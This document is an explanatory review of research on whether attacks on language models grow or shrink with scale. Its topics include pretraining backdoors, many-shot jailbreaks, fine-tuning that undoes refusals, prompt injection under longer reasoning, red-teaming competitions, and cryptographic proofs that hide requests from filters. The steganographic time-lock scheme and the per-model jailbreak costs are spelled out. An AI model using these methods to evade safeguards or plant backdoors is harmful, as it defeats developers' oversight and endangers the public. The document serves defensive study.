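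Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach a model, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training. In a separate test, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

Later work has tested whether the effects of poisoning survive further training, with mixed results on model size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted in pretraining could persist through clean post-training. In one hard test, where the trigger could appear anywhere in the input, a model with 1.7 billion parameters did what the attacker wanted in 4.8% of attempts after the last stage of training, compared with 1.3% for a model with 0.6 billion. Models pretrained without poison never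 did. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be an effect of size. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, hundreds of times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so it remains unclear whether a few hundred documents would be enough for the behaviour to persist.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that ordinary training to follow instructions removed more of a subtler kind of poisoning from larger models. The planted text appeared in public discussions and favoured one named entity over another. In a base model with 65 million parameters, the highest dose raised the preference for the favoured entity by 18.6 percentage points. After instruction training, 7.4 points remained, or about 40%. At 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% remained. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current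 standards, and a mild preference may be easier to remove than a backdoor, which ordinary training examples never trigger.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied random corruption of training data, rather than poisoning with a hidden aim. It measured how much the corruption reduces a model's general skill at predicting clean text, and found that larger models were more sensitive to it.

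### Long prompts

An attacker who can't change the training data can still teach a model through its prompt, because language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. During 2023, the longest input some models could accept grew from an essay to several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that use this space for hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

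Against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples did not work at all and 256 worked consistently. On a questionnaire about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4, give the harmful answers. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the probability $P$ of a harmful response followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is large when a harmful response is unlikely. $C$ reflects how large it is at the start, $\alpha$ how quickly it falls as examples are added, and $K$ the level below which more examples can't lower it.

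Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelling them from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. Larger models tended to have a higher $\alpha$, so the attack worked on them with fewer examples. Performance on harmless tasks follows similar power laws, and larger models are often better at learning those tasks from examples too. It may therefore be hard to remove the weakness without damaging their ability to learn useful tasks from examples.

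Safety training raised $C$ but hardly changed $\alpha$, even when the training included examples of the attack. If $K$ is zero, the number of examples needed to bring the left side down to some level $L$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If safety training doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many examples when $\alpha = 0.5$, but only twice as many when $\alpha = 1$. The same gain from safety training therefore protects a model less if it learns faster from its prompt. This poses a problem for the scale claim, which depends on larger models benefiting more from their safety training.

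Changing the prompt worked better than changing the weights. For one attack with 205 examples, adding warning text before and after the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), also reports that classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model was more successful than fine-tuning, which only delayed the jailbreak. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how much the warnings would degrade performance in ordinary use.

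These success rates are out of date. Anthropic had put some mitigations in place by the time it published the attack. In January 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates below 5% for this attack on harmful requests to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, though rewording the requests raised the rate to as much as 25%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) still found the same kind of power law in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

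### Undoing safety training

A little further training can undo a model's refusals. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing data, because a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a small safety set, and a little further training then disturbs it. According to their theorem, the loss of fit to each set is inversely proportional to the set's size:

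$$|D_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the amount of data in set $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change in how well the model fits it. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large, the fit to the safety set worsens 100,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more. The theorem relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which they call their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as compressing all the data together, so the order of training plays no part, although safety training comes last in practice.

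One study tested the effect of size on Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The larger models' behaviour worsened faster at first and more slowly after that. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining when the researchers compared copies of a small model, TinyLlama, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

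The fast initial drop could mean that larger models revert more strongly to their earlier behavior, or only that they learn faster from whatever examples come next. In a separate test, models that had seen more safe examples ended up worse after unsafe training than models that had seen fewer, which is hard to explain by learning speed alone. But that test did not compare models of different sizes within a family. Ji and colleagues leave measuring how elasticity changes with the number of parameters to future work, so the evidence for a size effect is still tentative.

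The idea is still used, for example in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which applies it to individual training examples. But later training doesn't always undo safety training so easily. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept most of their safety gains. Their later training had a different goal from the safety training, whereas Ji and colleagues trained models on the direct opposite of what the models had just learned. A company adapting a model to its own work may be closer to the helpfulness case, while someone deliberately removing refusals is training against what the model learned, as Ji and colleagues did.

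### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer makes them harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks they studied.

Many of their tasks had unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker used to push it towards a wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing the attacker's hidden instructions. In most of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. On some arithmetic tasks it rose before it fell, apparently because a model with very little time to reason couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

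Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. When the researchers retried attacks that had worked at one level on the other levels, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

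More reasoning helped much less when the rules were vague. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking model up to 25 attempts to rewrite each harmful request. It often removed the sign of bad intent and asked a general question whose answer would also serve the harmful purpose. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts however long the target model reasoned. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their scoring and OpenAI's policies, under which it may be correct to answer the reworded question. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix an unclear one. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker may get useful information even from an answer the policies allow. When the researchers instead tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's policies, longer reasoning did make the models more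 robust.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. At the longest setting, Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35% at the shortest, and it protected a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The prompts again included an explicit rule to ignore injected instructions. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models refused plainly worded harmful requests.

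Those figures count only the final answer. Many open models show their reasoning to the user, and there longer reasoning made things worse. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, one 14-billion-parameter model kept injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time at the shortest reasoning setting and less than 20% at the longest. Wu and colleagues note that this failure matters little for prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants to control the final output. It matters more for secrets and dangerous instructions, which a reader can copy from the reasoning.

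Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Some models can use outside tools while they reason, so an injected instruction may do damage before the model gives a final answer. In a simulation, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning limit was 100 tokens, but in only about 87% when the limit was 8,000. Contestants in a public competition also got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning, at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

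The benefit of longer reasoning may also depend on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation during use helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for instance after adversarial training, and that parameter count did not explain the pattern. If so, longer reasoning can supplement safety training but can't replace it.

In 2026 tests, the benefit of longer reasoning depended on the attack. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high, so nearly all the gain came between low and medium effort. The gain was much smaller in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which used a model trained for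 prompt injection to attack GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker's success rate on a single attempt was 19.4% at low effort and 17.6% at high effort. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4% and 43.6%. OpenAI's 2025 web-page test used much simpler injections, so its near-zero attack success rates are probably a poor guide to how models handle an attacker who learns from failures.

### Which threats grow with scale

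The direction depends on the threat and on whether parameters or reasoning increase.

| Threat | What increases | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples in fine-tuning data | Parameters | Grows in most model series; shrinks in Gemma 2 |
| Backdoors planted in pretraining data | Parameters and training data | Number of documents needed stays about the same, up to 13 billion parameters |
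| Mild bias planted in pretraining data | Parameters | Shrinks after instruction training, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Long prompts full of harmful examples | Parameters | Grew in the Claude 2.0 family |
| Reversal of safety training | Parameters | Probably grows, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Attacks on clear rules | Reasoning | Shrinks, but only slightly against a trained attacker |
| Reworded requests under vague rules | Reasoning | Little change |
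| Leaks through visible reasoning and unsafe tool calls during reasoning | Reasoning | Grows |

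## Attack tests on released models

Attack tests on released models cover the systems people use, with their safeguards switched on. A tester who gets dangerous instructions out of a commercial chatbot has got past everything its developer set up, as a real attacker would have to. Most of the controlled experiments, by contrast, stop at about 13 billion parameters and leave out the filters and monitors that companies add to their products.

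Attack tests on released models can't isolate the effect of size, because two companies' products also differ in pretraining data, safety training, external filters and how much work went into finding jailbreaks before release. If the larger model resists attacks better, any of these could be the cause. Leading companies also rarely publish parameter counts, so most comparisons measure capability instead of size.

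A test result also applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after a fix. Testing that jailbreak before and after the fix would have given opposite results, even though the product's name stayed the same.

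### Expert attacks on leading systems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The time needed to find a jailbreak had risen sharply, though. The Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak on the earlier system, but needed over 7 hours on the later one and had to invent a new jailbreak.

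Two systems are too few to show a trend, and Davies (2025), whose team at the Institute runs these tests, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The 10-minute figure mainly shows that the first developer had not blocked an attack anyone could look up. Experts also need to do the hours of work only once if the jailbreak is universal. Still, a novice would probably need far longer than 7 hours to develop one.

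The Institute attributes the second system's longer resistance to effort and investment in additional safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations, and faster repair of jailbreaks that testers report. Davies's team had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on such repairs, so this account is partly first-hand. Davies said some people had expected models to become hard to jailbreak once they understood a situation well enough, but the Institute had not seen evidence that this was the main driver.

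The best support for it comes from tests of a single model on different topics. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Size and capability can't explain this gap, because they were the same in both tests. If the model resisted jailbreaking mainly because it understood users' intentions better, that understanding should have helped on the other topics too. But part of the gap may exist because, as the Institute points out, topics with few harmless uses are easier to defend, since a developer can block more requests without turning away legitimate users.

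Protection also varied across companies. Some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, had improved much less than closed ones, and a summary of Davies's talk describes them as 15 times easier to compromise.

### What an R² of 0.097 means

To check the link with capability directly, the Institute plotted models' robustness against their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It reported an R² of 0.097. R² is the square of the correlation coefficient $r$, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a chart follow a straight line:

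$$r = \sqrt{0.097} \approx 0.31$$

The positive sign means that more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust. But the best straight line through the points accounts for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness. Predicting each model's robustness from its GPQA score would give errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time.

This is good evidence that a buyer can't infer a model's security from its capability. It is weaker evidence that capability has no effect, because the sample was small. If the chart covers all 19 models in the underlying benchmark, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. All of the models were also fairly advanced, and a relationship is harder to see across a narrow range, just as height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players.

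The data came from a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models that acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant or medical records clerk. The contestants didn't know which model they were facing. They had to make it break its rules, either by talking to it directly or by prompt injection.

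Attackers in the competition made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Prompt injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some not in the competition. With one attempt per job, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of jobs, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. The Institute's robustness measure is the average success rate of these selected attacks, so it reflects how well models resist a fixed set of proven attacks, many of them developed against other models.

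Two pairs of OpenAI models illustrate the weak correlation. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and more capable, yet Zou and colleagues found no proportional difference in robustness. The second pair is one of the few comparisons of commercial products that provide evidence about the effect of size, but it is only one pair, and outsiders don't know how the two models' safety training differed.

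### Newer models in 2026

A second competition gave almost the same correlation. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). This time all the attacks were prompt injections, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done from its user. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

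Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between attack success rate and GPQA score was −0.31, so more capable models again did slightly better, but with 13 models a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

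Capability and robustness were more closely related within one company's range. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Haiku was the only one of the three that reasoned before answering, which should, if anything, have made it more robust. One developer probably trains its models in similar ways, so this comparison tests the scale claim more fairly than one across companies. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier, so newer training can improve robustness without any increase in size.

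Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, also reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attack success did not vary consistently with capability. Fixed tests soon go out of date, so Gray Swan has repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

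The differences between companies were even larger in July 2026, when FAR.AI tested four flagship models for help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and made 1,000 random combinations of them, plus 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains.

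| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The last two costs, from FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds because the researchers found no successful attacks to price. The zeros are consistent with the UK Institute's record of breaking every system, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind a determined expert would use. Their test measures whether a developer has blocked common, cheap attacks. They note that the necessary defences are public and already used by other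 companies, which fits the view that effort explains much of the difference.

They also tested the older Grok 4.3, in which expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology, compared with none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. As in the Institute's tests, protection improved on only one topic, which suggests targeted work on biology more than a general gain in understanding.

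### Small open models

Researchers do know the parameter counts of open-weight models. The largest attack test comparing these models is *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* by Wang, He and colleagues (2026). They tested 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. They asked each question directly and with a range of jailbreaks, including automated searches and conversations that turn harmful step by step. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 61% of the models.

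Model size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the models by size matches their order by vulnerability, was +0.11. But the average combines simple and sophisticated attacks, which showed different patterns. Two attacks that wrap a request in a long, elaborate text tended to succeed more often against larger models, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. One of them succeeded 34.3% of the time against a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters and 61.4% of the time against the version with 1.7 billion.

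In the StableLM 2 family, the larger model resisted direct harmful requests better but was more vulnerable to one of the elaborate attacks. The chat model with 1.6 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 75.7% of direct requests, compared with 18.6% for the version with 12 billion, which Wang and colleagues added as a larger baseline. Under the elaborate attack, the rates were 80.0% for the smaller model and 94.3% for the larger.

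The likely reason is that a small model often can't follow a complicated attack. Wang and colleagues measured how relevant the models' answers were to the attacker's question, and the families that seemed to resist complex attacks best gave the least relevant answers, so their low attack success rates reflect confusion more than safety. The same reversal appeared with general capability, as more capable models were much better at refusing direct requests (a correlation of −0.71 between capability and attack success) but more vulnerable to the step-by-step conversations (+0.54). Wei and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2023, that new skills would bring new weaknesses.

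The results were more favourable for the amount of training text. Models trained on more text better resisted direct requests (−0.49) and an attack that adds meaningless characters (−0.52), but the effect on sophisticated attacks was close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on a wider variety of text and are less easily disrupted by unusual inputs.

Differences in training could outweigh differences in size. One model with 1.5 billion parameters had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and attacks on it succeeded 28.9% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded 6.7% and 1.6% of the time on two other models of the same size, which had learned from the same family of models but with examples of reasoning about safety included. Because all three models were the same size and learned from similar sources, this is some of the clearest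 evidence that safety training can matter more than parameter count, at least among small models.

In a smaller study, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) concluded that model size does not predict robustness, but their data can't quite support that. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, which is fairly strong and means that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) because, with only seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to pass the usual threshold. The result is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

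Size isn't decisive for individual models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the prompts, while Mistral's model with 7 billion did so for 62.0%. These rates depend heavily on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman used Microsoft's Phi-4, which was also one of the seven models under test, and they had not yet checked its judgments against human ones. Under their earlier method, which searched answers for standard refusal phrases, Llama 3.1 appeared more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3. Much of that gap arose because the program searched for phrases with straight apostrophes and missed refusals with curly ones.

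### When the attacker's model improves too

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link between capability and robustness. The researchers used 22 open models as attackers, first giving them a little further training to remove their refusals so that they would write jailbreaks. They tested these attackers against 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. An attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests and could revise most of its attacks after seeing the target's replies. The researchers measured the capability of both attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

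More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this, the researchers converted each test score $s$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, to the logarithm of its odds, $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. They defined the capability gap between attacker and target as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{attacker}}) - \operatorname{logit}(s_{\text{target}})$$

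and fitted a line that predicts the attack success rate $P$ from it:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

These constants are the medians across targets. If the attacker and target score the same, $\delta$ is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate is 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%, and 8% if those scores are reversed.

The targets' capability alone explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable they were to the best attacker, compared with under 10% in the Gray Swan data. One reason for the difference is that Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, whereas the competition used only advanced models. The attackers also differed. Many of the study's targets were more capable than all of its attacking models, but the competition drew on the best ideas of nearly 2,000 people.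 Even a capable target may have little advantage against attackers that strong.

The 83% figure also excludes four early Llama models, which were far more robust than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, so here too a developer's effort could outweigh capability. The training had a drawback in some cases, because the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests. A test that counts only successful attacks would not detect these refusals, but the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

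The 83% also does not show that capability itself made the targets robust. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers have had longer to learn how to train them for safety. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure the computation each developer spent on safety training, but companies rarely disclose it.

The researchers used the fitted line to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The forecast fixes the human MMLU-Pro score at 89.8% and assumes that current attack methods stay representative. The researchers acknowledge that human attackers do improve, because they carry tricks from one target to the next. Attackers can also use AI models to help them. Davies reported that the Institute's attackers had built more sophisticated systems whenever defenders had made progress, and expected this to continue.

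If robustness depends on the gap between attacker and target, progress on both sides can cancel out. Suppose a new generation of models doubles the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro. If attackers and defenders both adopt it, $\delta$ and the predicted success rate stay the same. If a company keeps its old model in service while an attacker upgrades, the odds of a successful attack rise by a factor of $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3. For an attacker and target that were evenly matched, this raises the predicted success rate from 31% to 60%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest the systems they already have in use whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

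## Mathematical limits on filters and on training

An attack test can show that a safeguard failed, but not whether a better one would have held. Some researchers have therefore asked whether any filter could succeed. The strongest negative answer comes from Ball and colleagues, who include the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. They published it in July 2025 and later released a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

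The researchers consider a model with one filter for prompts and another for answers. Companies like filters because they can respond to a new jailbreak by updating the filter instead of retraining the model. But the filter has to be smaller and faster than the model to keep the product fast and cheap. The researchers started from this difference, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). If the model can do more computation than the filter, an attacker may be able to hide a request in a form that only the model can decode.

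### Messages that take time to open

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. These puzzles seal a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

In a small example, we start with 2 and square the number ten times, replacing each square with its remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers can't share the work.

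Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11, which gives them a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat after every 60 powers, where 60 comes from (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the puzzle's maker can use 4 as the exponent instead:

$$2^{1024} \equiv 2^{4} = 16 \pmod{77}$$

The symbol ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder after division by 77.

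Anyone can factor 77, or notice that the results repeat. Real puzzles therefore use the product of two primes so large that nobody can work them out from the product. The maker then needs only a few thousand multiplications to find the solution, even if everyone else needs a billion squarings. By encrypting a message with the solution as the key, the maker keeps it unreadable until someone has done the work. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, but cryptographers have known the problem for decades without finding one. (A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Other kinds may resist one, but Ball and colleagues left extending their proof to those for future work.)

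### Hiding a request in ordinary text

A puzzle pasted into a prompt would look like a long random number, and a filter could simply block it. Ball and colleagues get around this by hiding the puzzle in the choice of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing at random. An attacker can take a model that writes harmless prompts and control its random choices:

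1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks like a series of coin flips.
3. The prompt-writing model uses these bits where it would normally use random ones. The resulting prompt reads like any other harmless prompt.
4. The model under attack works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

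A reader can't always recover the bits from a single word. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/4 and two bits determine the choice. One of the four possible pairs selects that word, and the other three select an alternative. If the alternative appears, the reader can't tell which of the three pairs produced it. The researchers' method carries this leftover randomness into the choice of the next word, so a long enough prompt lets the reader recover all the bits.

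A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the attacker's bits from random ones. It therefore can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from a harmless one, because the same model writes both and only the source of the bits differs. A fast filter that could do so would also be a fast way to recognise time-lock puzzles, and the proof assumes that no such method exists. If the filter lets harmless prompts through, it has to let the attacker's through as well. Ordinary users see nothing odd, because when the model tries to decode a harmless prompt, it almost always gets nonsense and then answers the prompt as written.

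The theorem applies only when the filter has far less computation than the model. If the model can do about $t$ steps for each token, the theorem covers filters whose number of steps grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on how hard the puzzles are. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $t$ is a million, $t^{\varepsilon}$ is 1,000. The theorem as stated does not cover a filter that always has a tenth of the model's computation, because a tenth of $t$ is far more than $t^{\varepsilon}$ when $t$ is large.

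### The theorems and their assumptions

This is the main one of five theorems. In the table, a filter is "efficient" if its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This standard definition covers almost any filter a company could run.

| What the filter does | Which filters fail | Main assumption | Does the model help the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure | It obeys hidden requests but shares no secret |
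| Checks prompts | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist | Yes, they share a secret key |
| Checks prompts | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists | Yes, it publishes a key for attackers to use |
| Checks prompts and answers | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles are secure, and harm is hard to recognise | It hides harm in its answers |
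| Edits prompts | All efficient filters | Some watermark survives the edits | Yes, they share a secret key |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The theorems that rely on these tools rule out much stronger filters, but only for a model that cooperates with the attacker, as it might if someone sabotaged it before release. Experiments with poisoned training data show that such sabotage is possible, although their backdoors used a simple trigger and no cryptography.

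The theorems about checking prompts also require that the filter accept harmless prompts and have no access to the model's weights while it runs. Harmless prompts must vary enough to carry the hidden bits, and harmful requests must be rare enough among all possible messages that the model doesn't decode one by accident.

In their theorem about answers, Ball and colleagues define an answer as harmful if its wording hides a puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful message. Neither the model nor the filter can directly check an answer against this definition. The hidden message represents harm that becomes clear only later, in the real world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. The theorem can also be read more literally, because a company has to check an answer within seconds, while a user who knows that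 it contains a hidden message can spend a week unlocking it.

The last theorem concerns filters that rewrite prompts. It uses watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in text that only someone with the key can detect. The attacker writes harmless-looking prompts with a watermark, and the sabotaged model gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the watermark. A filter that edits the prompt can't prevent this if the watermark survives the edits. But no known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem may not cover a filter that rewrites each prompt from scratch.

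### From constructed models to real ones

All five theorems are about constructed models. The researchers start with any model and show that a modified version exists for which filters fail. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by co-author Greg Gluch, point out that this does not make a given, honestly trained model vulnerable. An ordinary model has no built-in routine for recovering hidden bits from the wording of a prompt. Quanta Magazine therefore overstates the results in reporting that they "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system".

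Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed model is contrived, but they give two main reasons to take it seriously. The first is that an outsider who can't inspect a model, such as a regulator, needs a filter that works for any model. A single counterexample rules out that guarantee, so they want auditors to have access to models' weights. This argument seems sound, but it matters less to a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think it solves hidden puzzles. The second reason is that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

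The main theorem does not rule out a filter on the answers, even against the constructed model, because the attacker hides the request but the model replies in plain text. Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and a recipe for a well-known poison is probably easier to recognise as harmful than a subtly discriminatory business plan. The attacker could ask the model to disguise its answer too, but the main theorem does not cover that further step.

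In a small experiment with real filters, the researchers also sent 1,097 published jailbreak prompts, unmodified, to Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma, which has 2 billion. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. The researchers then gave the prompts that passed to three models that other developers had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, and used the same filter to check the answers. Between 20% and 23% of the original prompts got past Llama Guard 2 at both stages, and between 66% and 71% got past ShieldGemma, though some of the answers may have been harmless.

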